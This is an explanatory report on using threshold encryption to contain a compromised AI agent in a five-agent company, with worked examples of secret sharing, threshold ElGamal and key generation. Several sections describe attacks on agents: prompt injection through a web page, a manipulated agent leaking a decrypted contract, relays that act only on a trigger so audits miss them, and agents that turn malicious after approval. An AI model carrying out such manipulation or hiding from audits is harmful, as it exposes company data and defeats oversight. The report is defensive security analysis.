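# Threshold encryption between AI agents: containing a compromised agent in a supply-chain attack

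## Agent networks, encryption and what one compromised agent exposes

Threshold encryption splits a secret key into pieces, called shares, and gives one to each of several holders. A set number of them must cooperate before anyone can read an encrypted message. Cryptographers developed the method decades before today's language models, but applying it to AI agents is a newer idea. If each agent in a group holds one share, an attacker who takes over a single agent should not be able to read anything with that share. This protection depends on attackers having to take over agents separately. If all the agents run the same software, an attacker who compromises it may get every share.

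An agent is a program that takes actions, such as calling tools, reading files and sending emails, and exchanges messages with other agents. The agents in this report usually run on language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or a shared environment. Common protocols for these networks are recent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, to November 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other, to April 2025. According to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, A2A treats a remote agent as an ordinary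 web application, and agents typically don't share memory or tools. An agent therefore learns about another agent's work mostly through messages.

A hypothetical company has five agents. The orchestrator takes requests from staff and hands out tasks. The research agent reads the web and outside documents, the finance agent handles budgets and invoices, the legal agent reviews contracts, and the coding agent writes and runs software. Any two can exchange messages, which makes ten possible conversations. The agents also share an encrypted archive of contracts, reports and past decisions, kept on a rented server that the company does not fully trust. The archive includes a draft agreement to buy a competitor.

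### Symmetric and public-key encryption

Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the message. AES-256-GCM, a common choice, uses a 256-bit key and also lets the recipient detect any change to the ciphertext. Symmetric encryption generally needs much less computation than asymmetric encryption (Barker, 2020, *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government*). But everyone who should read the message needs a copy of the key, and an attacker can steal it from any of them.

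Public-key encryption gives each party two keys, a public one that anyone may know and a private one that stays with its owner. Anyone can encrypt a message to the finance agent with its public key, and only its private key can decrypt the result. A private key can also produce a digital signature, which others check with the public key. Public-key operations are slow, so systems mostly use them to set up a symmetric key. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, one agent picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, and the other picks *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup>. Both can then compute *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> and derive their key from it. An eavesdropper sees *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and *g*<sup>*b*</sup> but, if the numbers are chosen well, cannot practically compute *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> from them. For a stored document, the writer encrypts the text under a fresh symmetric key and then encrypts that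 short key to the reader's public key.

### One stolen agent under three arrangements

Suppose an attacker copies every key the finance agent holds and can also copy ciphertext from the network and the archive server. How much the attacker can read depends on how the company arranged its keys.

| Arrangement | Conversations open to a thief of the finance agent's keys | Conversations open to whoever controls the machine in the middle | Archive documents open to the thief |
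|---|---|---|---|
| TLS through a gateway | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | TLS does not cover stored files |
| A separate key for each pair | 4 of 10 | none | every document addressed to the finance agent |
| One group key | 10 of 10 | none | all |

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current specification of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. TLS protects data only between the two machines that share a connection. Companies often put proxies or gateways between their programs, and Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that these commonly close the TLS session and open a new one. Each message is then plaintext inside the gateway, which makes the gateway a more valuable target than any of the five agents.

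Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, find that routers forwarding agents' requests to the companies that run language models hold the entire exchange in plaintext by design. Some operators abuse this access. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, cite a measurement of 428 routers on public sale, of which 9 injected code into responses and 17 used credentials that the researchers had planted. Applying these findings to a gateway between two agents is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the gateway also decrypts everything it forwards.

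TLS limits how far back the damage reaches. Version 1.3 normally creates a new key for each connection and discards it afterwards. A thief who steals the finance agent's keys on Tuesday can read the connections open at that point and pose as the agent in new ones, but cannot decrypt traffic recorded last month.

With a separate key for each pair of agents, the machine in the middle carries only ciphertext. A network of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each agent holds *n* − 1 of the keys, so stealing one agent's keys exposes 2/*n* of the conversations, or 40% with five agents and 10% with twenty. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) covers 626 agents that already work this way. They set up keys by Diffie–Hellman and encrypt end to end with AES-256-GCM, so the relays can read only sources, destinations, ports, packet sizes and timing. The 2/*n* figure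 somewhat understates the risk, though. If all work in the five-agent company passes through the orchestrator, only four conversations take place, and stealing the orchestrator's keys exposes all of them.

Pairwise keys also don't protect the archive from a compromised agent. To let all five agents read the draft agreement, its writer must encrypt the document's key separately with each agent's public key, so any one of the five private keys can open the document. The agents can't discard archive keys after use, as TLS does, because the keys must still work years later.

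A single group key has the same weakness, and it also exposes the messages. Anyone who steals it from one agent can read everything the group sends, and can impersonate any other agent unless the agents also sign their messages. Replacing the key protects only new messages, because the thief can still use the old key to decrypt any ciphertext they copied. A better option is Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted group chat that renews keys as members join and leave. AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* describes an experimental way to run A2A over MLS, whereas A2A's standard options encrypt only the channel. MLS prevents relays from reading messages, but every current member can still read whatever the group receives.

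To read anything that all five agents can read, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them and can pick the weakest. If each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, and it grows with every agent the company adds. This risk is the reason to split the archive key, for example so that each decryption requires any three of the five agents. The finance agent's share would then open nothing by itself. Both the 23% figure and the benefit of the split depend on the assumption that agents are compromised independently.

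### Stolen keys, seized machines and manipulated agents

An attacker who steals only the keys can go unnoticed, because the agent carries on as before. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials and suggest keeping private keys in hardware that makes them hard to copy. Short lifetimes work well against impersonation but help much less with an archive whose keys have to last.

An attacker who controls the agent's machine can also see plaintext whenever the agent decrypts something for its own work, and can replace the agent's program with their own. They can make protected hardware decrypt for them even though the key never leaves it.

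An attacker can manipulate an agent without stealing its keys or compromising its machine. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and often fails to keep them apart, so the research agent may follow commands contained in a web page it reads. This is called prompt injection, and an agent directed this way is a manipulated agent. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text cannot make it reveal them. That is a sensible rule against theft, but the model still influences which documents the agent opens and where it sends them. A manipulated finance agent could decrypt the draft agreement through the proper procedure and then email it to a stranger, without any failure in the cryptography.

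Cryptographers also classify attackers by whether the compromised party still follows the protocol. A passive attacker reads everything the party sees but lets it behave correctly. An active attacker can also make the party break the protocol, for instance by sending false values or refusing to answer. A proof of security against passive attackers does not establish security against active ones.

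Routers that relay traffic between an agent and a model can read that traffic or alter it. Of the four attacks that Xie and colleagues consider, one scans traffic for credentials and changes nothing. The other three alter the model's response on its way to the agent. One of these swaps a software package for a lookalike, and another acts only when a chosen trigger appears, so an auditor's test requests get unaltered responses. Luo and colleagues argue that users consent to a relay reading their traffic, but not to it changing what the agent executes. They propose that the model provider sign the parts of a response that the agent will act on. Signing doesn't keep a message secret from the relay, so their scheme includes an optional encryption layer.

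### Supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack enters through a component that the victim installs or relies on, such as a software package, a model or a tool. Suppose all five agents use the same small open-source package to format their messages. An attacker obtains the maintainer's password and publishes an update that formats messages as before but also sends any keys it finds in memory to an outside server. Each agent installs the update the next time it restarts, which gives the attacker the keys of all five without having to break into any of them.

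The first list of AI agent risks from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes an entry that TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives as "Compromised tools, prompts, plugins, or agents alter behavior or expose data." In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) describe a "rug pull", in which an agent behaves well until it is approved, then turns malicious after a later update. They advise fixing each dependency to one version or cryptographic hash and checking newer versions before approving them. They add that inspecting code in advance cannot prove it safe, so operators also have to watch what it does at run time.

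### How a compromise spreads between agents

An attacker who compromises one agent may be able to reach others. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and sort attackers by where they start: outside the system, at the user's interface, inside one or more member agents, or in shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or the message router. They also identify the risk of "containment failure", in which an attacker's influence spreads beyond the agent it entered. Experiments on language-model agents have shown malicious instructions passing from agent to agent in this way.

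Their running example fits the five agents well. Outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email. In the company, the research agent would summarise a poisoned web page, the orchestrator would turn the summary into a task, and the coding agent would carry it out. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread of a compromise to agents forwarding messages, summarising them and storing them in shared memory. The layout of the network affects how fast a compromise spreads, and shared memory makes it much harder to undo. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery far less than spread, particularly where memories or newly created agents outlive the original break-in. Schroeder de Witt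 and colleagues argue more generally that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. They deliberately look ahead to threats that few people have yet observed, so their paper is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

Yang and colleagues also warn that a failure in a multi-agent system does not show that interaction between the agents caused it. The influence they describe is different from access to secrets. In threshold encryption, containment means limiting what an attacker gains from the agents already compromised. Splitting the archive key can limit what a stolen agent reads, but it does not stop that agent from sending poisoned messages to the other four.

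### The security proposals of 2026

OWASP (2025) named insecure communication between agents as a separate risk. A series of proposals followed, most of which combine proof of identity with encrypted connections and signatures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard advice, which is to use TLS 1.3 for all traffic between agents, sign messages, and encrypt sensitive content end to end so that proxies cannot read it. It also lists mutual TLS among the ways to verify an agent's identity. In mutual TLS both sides present certificates, whereas ordinary TLS usually authenticates only the server. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, take a similar approach and apply existing identity standards to agents. By September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards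 for the internet, had adopted their draft.

Budzyn and colleagues, at the telecoms company Orange, describe an architecture in which each agent has an identifier and public keys on a permissioned ledger, a blockchain with restricted membership. Each agent receives short-lived credentials for one task at a time. Agents connect by mutual TLS and agree on keys using a classical and a quantum-resistant method together, because the quantum-resistant methods are newer and have had less scrutiny. Each message also has a signed envelope, because an agent in the middle of a chain could otherwise alter the message between two secure connections. Optional zero-knowledge proofs let an agent show that a message obeys a policy without revealing the message.

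The design also includes a "trust threshold", a minimum behaviour score that an agent must reach before the orchestrator gives it a task. An agent that scores too low automatically loses its credentials. This threshold is unrelated to threshold encryption.

This architecture would give a fair amount of protection against a thief who has the finance agent's keys. Monitoring might catch the thief's unusual behaviour, and revocation would then block new connections once the ledger registers the change, after a short delay. The thief would still have anything already decrypted. Budzyn and colleagues also acknowledge that authenticated channels alone are insufficient, and that a malicious result still passes the zero-knowledge check if it conforms to the policy.

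Other proposals strengthen identity and record-keeping. *InterSAGE* (2026) ties an agent's identity to its developer, code package, operator and place of deployment, and keeps cryptographic audit trails of the agent's actions. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how that version of A2A handles signatures on agent cards, the files in which agents advertise their addresses and skills. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but not that its owner is trustworthy. Ghumare also warns that when agents pass a credential along a chain inside their messages, every agent in the chain can read it.

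*TrustedARI* (2026) is an exception because it splits a key. An agent and the service that routes its requests act as a single TLS client, and the key that encrypts the requests stays divided between them, so neither can encrypt a request alone. The split covers the two parties' traffic to an outside provider. It does not give a group of agents joint control over a shared archive.

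## How threshold encryption works

The company wants any three of its five agents to be able to open the archive, and any two to learn nothing from their shares. Cutting the key into five parts would not achieve this, because each stolen part would reveal a fifth of the key and losing one part would make the rest useless.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With physical locks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. A cabinet that any three of five agents can open needs 10 locks and 6 keys per agent, because for every pair of agents, there must be one lock that neither can open. These numbers grow exponentially with the size of the group, whereas Shamir's method gives each holder a single number no longer than the secret.

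### Splitting a secret into shares

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, *t* points determine exactly one polynomial of degree *t* − 1 or less. For a *t*-of-*n* threshold, whoever splits the secret *s* picks *t* − 1 random numbers and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial whose constant term is the secret:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*t*−1</sup>

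Holder number *i* receives the share *f*(*i*), and the secret is *f*(0), which nobody receives.

The arithmetic is modular, so each result is replaced by its remainder on division by a prime *q* that is larger than both the secret and the number of holders. Division still works; for example, dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

Suppose the secret key to the archive is 7, *q* is 11 and both random coefficients are 1, so that *f*(*x*) = 7 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup> modulo 11. The orchestrator, agent 1, gets the share 9. The research agent gets 2, the finance agent 8, the legal agent 5 and the coding agent 4. These numbers are small enough to check by hand, but in a real system they would be nearly 80 digits long.

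Any three agents can recover the secret by Lagrange interpolation, which finds the value of the polynomial at zero from *t* of its other values. Each share is multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on which agents take part. For agent *i*, the coefficient is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over all the other participants *j*. If agents 1, 2 and 3 take part, the coefficients are 3, −3 and 1, and −3 is the same as 8 modulo 11. The weighted sum is 3 × 9 + 8 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 51, which is 7 modulo 11. Agents 3, 4 and 5 would use the coefficients 10, 7 and 6 and also get 7.

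Splitting a key this way protects against loss as well as theft. Shamir recommends setting *n* = 2*t* − 1, which gives the company's three-of-five split. If two of the five shares were lost and a thief copied two of the remaining three, the company could still recover the key, but the thief could not.

### Why *t* − 1 shares fit every secret equally well

A thief with *t* − 1 shares can guess the secret no better than someone with none. Any guess *s*′ adds a point at *x* = 0 to the *t* − 1 points the thief already has, and exactly one polynomial of degree *t* − 1 or less passes through all *t* points. So for each possible secret, exactly one choice of random coefficients would have produced the stolen shares. Since all choices of coefficients were equally likely, the stolen shares were equally likely to appear whatever the secret is.

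A thief who has the shares of agents 1 and 2, which are 9 and 2, can't narrow down the secret. A secret of 0 fits these shares with the polynomial 6*x* + 3*x*<sup>2</sup>, a secret of 1 fits them with 1 + 10*x* + 9*x*<sup>2</sup>, and so on up to 10. By the interpolation formula, the secret equals agent 3's share plus 10, modulo 11, but that share could be any of the eleven possible values.

The proof depends on modular arithmetic. If the company used ordinary whole numbers with no negative coefficients, agent 1's share would be the sum of the secret and the two coefficients. Anyone who saw a share of 9 would then know that the secret is at most 9.

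This result is a theorem that holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, whether the shares belong to people, safes or AI agents. It covers only what the shares themselves reveal, not anything else the group publishes or how likely an attacker is to obtain a third share.

### Decrypting while the key stays split

With secret sharing alone, somebody has to collect three shares and rebuild the key whenever the company wants to use it. Whoever does this can then open every document in the archive without asking anyone again. In *Threshold cryptosystems*, Desmedt and Frankel (1990) reject this approach for public-key systems because the party who collects the shares might keep the key, and replacing a public key is hard.

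In their scheme, the holders never send their shares to anyone. Each one uses its share to compute a partial result from the ciphertext, and a combiner multiplies the results together to get the message. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, make this part of the definition: several parties carry out the work of a cryptographic algorithm without combining the secret key in any single place. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

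Desmedt and Frankel built on ElGamal encryption, a public-key method that works like a Diffie–Hellman exchange in which the recipient's half never changes. The company first picks a prime *p* and a number *g* whose powers modulo *p* repeat every *q* steps. In the toy example, *p* is 23 and *g* is 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1 before they repeat, so *q* is 11. Calculations with exponents therefore use arithmetic modulo 11, as the shares do, while calculations with the powers use arithmetic modulo 23.

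The public key is *h* = *g*<sup>*s*</sup>. With a secret key of 7, that is 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, which leaves 13.

To encrypt a message *m*, the sender picks a fresh random number *r* and computes two values, *u* = *g*<sup>*r*</sup> and *c* = *m* × *h*<sup>*r*</sup>. The factor *h*<sup>*r*</sup> masks the message. Suppose the message is 9 and *r* is 3. Then *u* is 8, the mask is 13<sup>3</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 12, and *c* is 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16. The ciphertext is (8, 16). In the company's archive, the message would be one document's symmetric key. The writer encrypts it once, to the group's public key, instead of once for each agent, and doesn't need to know who holds shares or how many holders have to cooperate.

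To help decrypt, an agent raises *u* to the power of its share and sends the result, called its partial decryption, to the combiner. The combiner then raises each partial decryption to that agent's interpolation coefficient and multiplies the results.

| Agent | Share (secret) | Partial decryption of (8, 16) | Coefficient if agents 1, 2 and 3 respond | Factor in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
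| 1, orchestrator | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9<sup>3</sup> → 16 |
| 2, research | 2 | 18 | 8 | 18<sup>8</sup> → 16 |
| 3, finance | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4, legal | 5 | 16 | – | – |
| 5, coding | 4 | 2 | – | – |

The product is 16 × 16 × 4 = 1024, which is 12 modulo 23, the mask the sender used. Dividing 16 by 12 modulo 23 means multiplying by 2, because 12 × 2 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. The result is 32, which is 9 modulo 23, the original message.

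The calculation works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. This lets the combiner do Lagrange interpolation in the exponent, which gives *u*<sup>*s*</sup> = *g*<sup>*rs*</sup> = *h*<sup>*r*</sup>. The private key, 7, never appears on any machine. If the combiner keeps the mask, 12, it can open this ciphertext again, but the next sender will choose a different *r* and so a different mask. To work out agent 1's share from its answer, the combiner would have to find which power of 8 gives 9. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which is easy to solve modulo 23, but every known method is far too slow on ordinary computers when the numbers are large.

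The agents don't have to talk to one another, which was the main practical advance over earlier proposals that needed many rounds of messages. Desmedt and Frankel describe two ways to apply the coefficients. Each holder can multiply its share by its coefficient before using it, which requires knowing who else is taking part, or the combiner can apply the coefficients afterwards, as in the table. A holder that computes the multiplied share must guard it as carefully as the original, since anyone can undo the multiplication.

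The choice of 2 as the generator matters too. The powers of 5 run through all 22 nonzero values modulo 23 before repeating, so with 5 as the generator, exponents would follow arithmetic modulo 22. Agent 1's coefficient requires division by 2, which is impossible modulo 22. Desmedt and Frankel first avoided the problem by using special number systems, then adopted a colleague's suggestion to use a generator whose powers repeat after a prime number of steps. They could not make the same approach work for RSA, the other main public-key method of the time, where exponents follow arithmetic modulo an even number that has to stay secret. They solved that problem in 1994 with Alfredo De Santis and Moti Yung.

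### Secrecy after the public key is out

Once the company publishes the number 13, the theorem about *t* − 1 shares is no longer enough to guarantee secrecy. Only one exponent between 0 and 10 turns 2 into 13, so the public key determines the secret key. An attacker in the toy example can find the secret key without any shares by listing the powers of 2 until they reach 13, which is the seventh power.

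The time this search would take protects a real key. The guarantee is now computational, not absolute, and it depends on an unproved assumption. Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, state two versions of it. The computational Diffie–Hellman problem is to calculate *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> from *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and *g*<sup>*b*</sup>. The decisional problem is only to tell *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> apart from a random power of *g*, which can't be harder and may be easier. Cryptographers widely believe that both are infeasible in well-chosen groups. If the decisional problem is hard, a thief with two shares, the public key and a copy of the ciphertext learns nothing useful about the draft agreement.

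A large quantum computer would solve both problems. This matters more for an archive than for most uses of encryption, because an attacker can copy the ciphertext from the rented server today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Splitting the key does not prevent this attack, because the attacker starts from the public key. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption standards by 2035, although it may permit hybrids that combine an old method with a quantum-resistant one.

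Quantum-resistant threshold encryption exists, but it has no standard yet. NIST has asked researchers to submit many kinds of threshold schemes for public study, and it reports receiving 60 proposals in three rounds of previews in 2026. Forty of them list signing among their categories and only seven list public-key encryption. A few others cover threshold homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. By November, NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions.

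### Making the key without a dealer

In the example so far, a dealer chose the polynomial and so knew the secret key and all five shares, at least for a moment. Desmedt and Frankel suggest that the dealer can "blow itself up" once it has handed out the shares. But if an attacker has tampered with the dealer's program, destroying the dealer afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker already has the key and can open every document anyone encrypts to it without compromising a single agent.

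In *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, Pedersen (1991) showed how the holders can generate the key together, which is now called distributed key generation. Each agent picks a random number, and the secret key is the sum of these numbers. Suppose the five agents pick 3, 10, 1, 6 and 9. These add up to 29, so the key is 7 modulo 11, but no agent sees more than its own number.

The agents can still compute the public key. Each publishes 2 raised to the power of its contribution, which gives 8, 12, 2, 18 and 6. The product of these values leaves a remainder of 13, which is the public key. Before any agent reveals its value, all five publish a commitment, which hides the value but prevents the agent from changing it later. This stops an agent from choosing its value based on the others.

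Each agent then uses its own random polynomial to split its contribution among all five agents, as a dealer would. Every agent adds up the five numbers it receives, including one from itself. Adding polynomials gives another polynomial, so each sum is a share of the total of the contributions. If the five polynomials add up to 7 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>, the agents get the shares in the table.

Without a trusted dealer, an agent can't assume that the numbers it receives are correct. A compromised agent could send inconsistent ones, and the group might not find out until it failed to decrypt something. In Pedersen's protocol, every agent therefore publishes *g* raised to the power of each coefficient in its polynomial. For the summed polynomial, the published values would be 2<sup>7</sup>, 2<sup>1</sup> and 2<sup>1</sup>, or 13, 2 and 2. The finance agent, which is agent 3 and holds the share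 8, computes 2<sup>8</sup> and gets 3. From the published values it computes 13 × 2<sup>3</sup> × 2<sup>9</sup>, where the exponents 3 and 9 are *x* and *x*<sup>2</sup> for agent 3, and also gets 3. If its share were 5, the first calculation would give 9, and the mismatch would show that something was wrong.

In the actual protocol, each agent runs this check on every number it receives before adding them up. If a check fails, the agent publishes the bad number together with the sender's signature on it, and stops. A compromised agent can therefore prevent the group from creating a key, but it exposes itself by doing so. Pedersen proves that the published values do not help a group of fewer than *t* members. The protocol also assumes that *n* is at least 2*t* − 1, so that honest members are in the majority. Five agents with a threshold of three exactly meet this condition.

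Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, describe a flaw, which they first reported in 1999, in this widely used protocol. An attacker who controls a small number of the parties can make some keys more likely than others. This breaks the assumption of a uniformly random key, on which many security proofs depend, though it does not reveal the key to the attacker. Their replacement guarantees uniformly random keys but requires more communication. They also found that Pedersen's simpler protocol is good enough for certain uses, including one type of threshold signature. Shoup and Gennaro recommend an earlier version of the corrected protocol for their own encryption schemes.

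Distributed key generation removes the dealer, but the combiner still sees the plaintext of whatever the agents decrypt. The risk from software that all five agents share also remains.

### Catching a false partial decryption

A compromised agent can also cheat during decryption. Suppose the research agent, agent 2, sends 3 instead of 18. The combiner's product is now 16 rather than 12, and 16 divided by 16 gives a message of 1. If that number is supposed to be the key to a document, AES-256-GCM decryption will fail. The failure shows that something went wrong, but not which agent caused it.

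In a group of five, the combiner could ask everyone and try all ten sets of three until one worked. This becomes impractical fairly quickly as the group grows, since with twenty agents and a threshold of ten, there are 184,756 sets.

A better solution is to make each agent prove that its answer is correct. During key generation, the group publishes a verification value for each agent, which is *g* raised to the power of its share. Agent 2's share is 2, so its verification value is 4. To show that 18 is an honest answer, agent 2 has to show that the exponent that takes 2 to 4 also takes 8 to 18, without revealing the exponent. Shoup and Gennaro use a proof devised by Chaum and Pedersen, which has three steps:

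1. Agent 2 picks a random number, say 5, and sends 2<sup>5</sup> and 8<sup>5</sup>, which leave 9 and 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. Agent 2 multiplies the challenge by its share, adds its random number and sends the result, 5 + 4 × 2 = 13, which leaves 2 modulo 11.

The verifier then makes two checks. It computes 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 and compares it with 9 × 4<sup>4</sup>, which also leaves 4. It computes 8<sup>2</sup>, which leaves 18, and compares it with 16 × 18<sup>4</sup>, which also leaves 18. Both pairs match, so it accepts the answer. The random number 5 hides the share in the last message, much as the mask hides the plaintext in a ciphertext.

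If agent 2 had sent a false partial decryption, it could have passed both checks for at most one of the possible challenges. Its chance of passing would be at most 1 in 11 here and negligible in a real group. In practice, the agent computes the challenge itself by hashing its first message with the values the proof is about, so it can send the whole proof at once. The combiner discards any answer whose proof fails and asks another agent. No proof can stop an agent from refusing to answer. A valid proof shows only that the agent did the arithmetic correctly, not that it should have agreed to decrypt the document.

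### Chosen-ciphertext attacks

The scheme so far protects a message from someone who holds only ciphertext and up to *t* − 1 shares. But the agents decrypt archive documents on request, and an attacker may be able to make some of those requests. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker gets other ciphertexts decrypted and uses the results to read the one they want.

Plain threshold ElGamal fails against this. Suppose the five agents have a rule that they won't help to open the draft agreement, whose ciphertext is (8, 16), without approval from a human lawyer. An attacker copies this ciphertext from the archive server. They multiply the first number by 2 and the second by 13, which adds 1 to the sender's random number. They then multiply the second number by 2, which doubles the hidden message. The result is (16, 2), which has no obvious connection to the original. The attacker submits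 it to the agents as an unimportant note. The agents see no reason to refuse, and the ciphertext decrypts to 18. The attacker halves this to get 9, the key to the draft agreement. The attacker needed no shares and lied only about what the file was.

In ordinary public-key encryption, a standard defence is for the sender to build redundancy into the ciphertext. The recipient decrypts it, checks the redundancy and keeps the result private if the check fails. Shoup and Gennaro, whose paper first appeared in 1998, explain why this doesn't work when the key is split among several agents. Nobody can run the check until the partial decryptions have been combined, and by then an attacker working with one of the agents may already have seen them. The check therefore has to come before any agent uses its share of the key, and it must work without any secret information.

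In their scheme TDH1, the sender adds a second value to the ciphertext that depends on the same random number *r*, together with a proof that the two values match. The agents use the same kind of proof for their partial decryptions. The base of the second value comes from hashing the rest of the ciphertext, so changing any part of it changes the base and invalidates the proof. An attacker would need *r* to repair the proof, and only the sender knows *r*. Each agent verifies the proof first and does not partially decrypt a ciphertext that fails. The altered ciphertext (16, 2) would fail this check.

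Shoup and Gennaro define security with a game. The attacker picks *t* − 1 agents and receives their shares, then can send any ciphertexts to the other agents and see the partial decryptions. Next, the attacker names two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them chosen at random, and has to guess which it is. Before guessing, the attacker can still request partial decryptions of any ciphertext except that one. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than random guessing. Shoup and Gennaro prove that TDH1 is secure if the computational Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, and that TDH2, a faster scheme, is secure if the decisional version is hard.

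Both proofs assume that the hash functions produce perfectly random outputs, which no real hash function does. Shoup and Gennaro regard such a proof as strong evidence of security, but not certainty. They acknowledge that other researchers have constructed schemes that are secure under this assumption but insecure with any real hash function, though those schemes are quite artificial. Their paper also shows why proofs are worth the effort. Several earlier papers had claimed that a simpler scheme was secure because the sender had to prove knowledge of *r*. Shoup and Gennaro showed that the usual argument for this fails because, for a certain kind of attacker who makes *k* requests, the proof's main procedure needs about 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps. They conclude only that nobody had proved the simpler scheme secure, not that it is insecure.

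The game does not let the attacker ask an honest agent to partially decrypt the target ciphertext. Without that rule no scheme could be secure, since an attacker with two shares needs only one more partial decryption. Whether an agent should answer a request is a policy decision, and the cryptography can only supply reliable information for it. Shoup and Gennaro do this with labels, short public texts that the sender attaches to a ciphertext and that nobody can alter afterwards. The draft agreement's label could say that it is acquisition material and that a human lawyer has to approve each request. Every agent reads the label before it computes anything, and the attacker can't replace it with the label of an unimportant note.

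The proofs also assume that the attacker chooses which agents to compromise before the keys exist. A real attacker would watch the network first, see which agent handles interesting documents and compromise that one. Das, Ren and Yang explain in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH* that the standard proof for threshold ElGamal can't cover an attacker who chooses this late. The proof simulates the whole system for the attacker without knowing the secret key. If the attacker then compromises another agent, the simulation has to produce a share that matches that agent's published verification value, and finding it would mean solving a discrete logarithm.

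This is a gap in the proof, and nobody has turned it into an attack on the scheme. Das and colleagues close it with two modified schemes, one of which is also secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Each agent holds extra values and adds an extra factor to its partial decryptions. This factor cancels out in normal use but gives the simulation the freedom it needs. The agents still don't need to communicate with each other, and both schemes are about as efficient as the originals. This stronger guarantee seems more relevant to a network of AI agents, where an attacker may well move from one agent to the next, but it still holds only if the attacker compromises at most *t* − 1 agents in total.

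### Threshold signatures and split storage

Threshold signature schemes also use a *t*-of-*n* threshold, and product descriptions don't always distinguish them from threshold encryption. In a threshold signature scheme, the agents share a signing key, and any *t* of them can sign on behalf of the group. The company could use one to require three agents to approve a payment, but it would not keep the archive secret. A thief with three signing shares can forge signatures until the company revokes the key, whereas stealing three decryption shares lets the thief read every archive document they have copied, even after the company replaces the key.

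Desmedt (1993), in a later paper also called *Threshold cryptosystems*, distinguishes sharing the power to regenerate a key from sharing the power to use it. Split storage shares the power to regenerate a key, which is kept in shares and reassembled for use. In an example from Shamir's original paper, executives carry magnetic cards, each with one share of the company's signing key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and then destroys the key. The executives have to trust the machine to destroy it.

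A current example is HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets for a company's software. By default, a new installation creates five shares with a threshold of three, as in the archive example (Antwi, 2026, *HashiCorp Vault*). When Vault starts, three operators enter their shares. Vault rebuilds what HashiCorp calls the unseal key and uses it to decrypt a root key, which gives access to the stored data.

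The root key then stays in the machine's memory until someone seals Vault again. An attacker who takes over the machine during that time doesn't need any shares. A single operator with full privileges can seal Vault immediately, but this limits the damage only if they notice the intrusion in time. The design protects a stolen backup or a server that is switched off much better than it protects a running server.

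Split storage takes less work to run, because the holders only have to act when the program starts. Threshold encryption requires three of the company's agents to be online and willing to answer each time anyone opens a document. Its advantage is that no machine ever holds a key that opens the whole archive.

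## What an attacker gains from one compromised agent

Suppose an attacker takes over the finance agent's machine on Tuesday and nobody notices until Friday. Under the three-of-five split, the attacker gets one share of the archive key, which cannot decrypt anything by itself, but also gets everything else on the machine and can act as the agent on the network. Threshold encryption protects the documents the agent has not opened, but it does much less to protect information the agent already has or to limit what the attacker can do with the agent's permissions.

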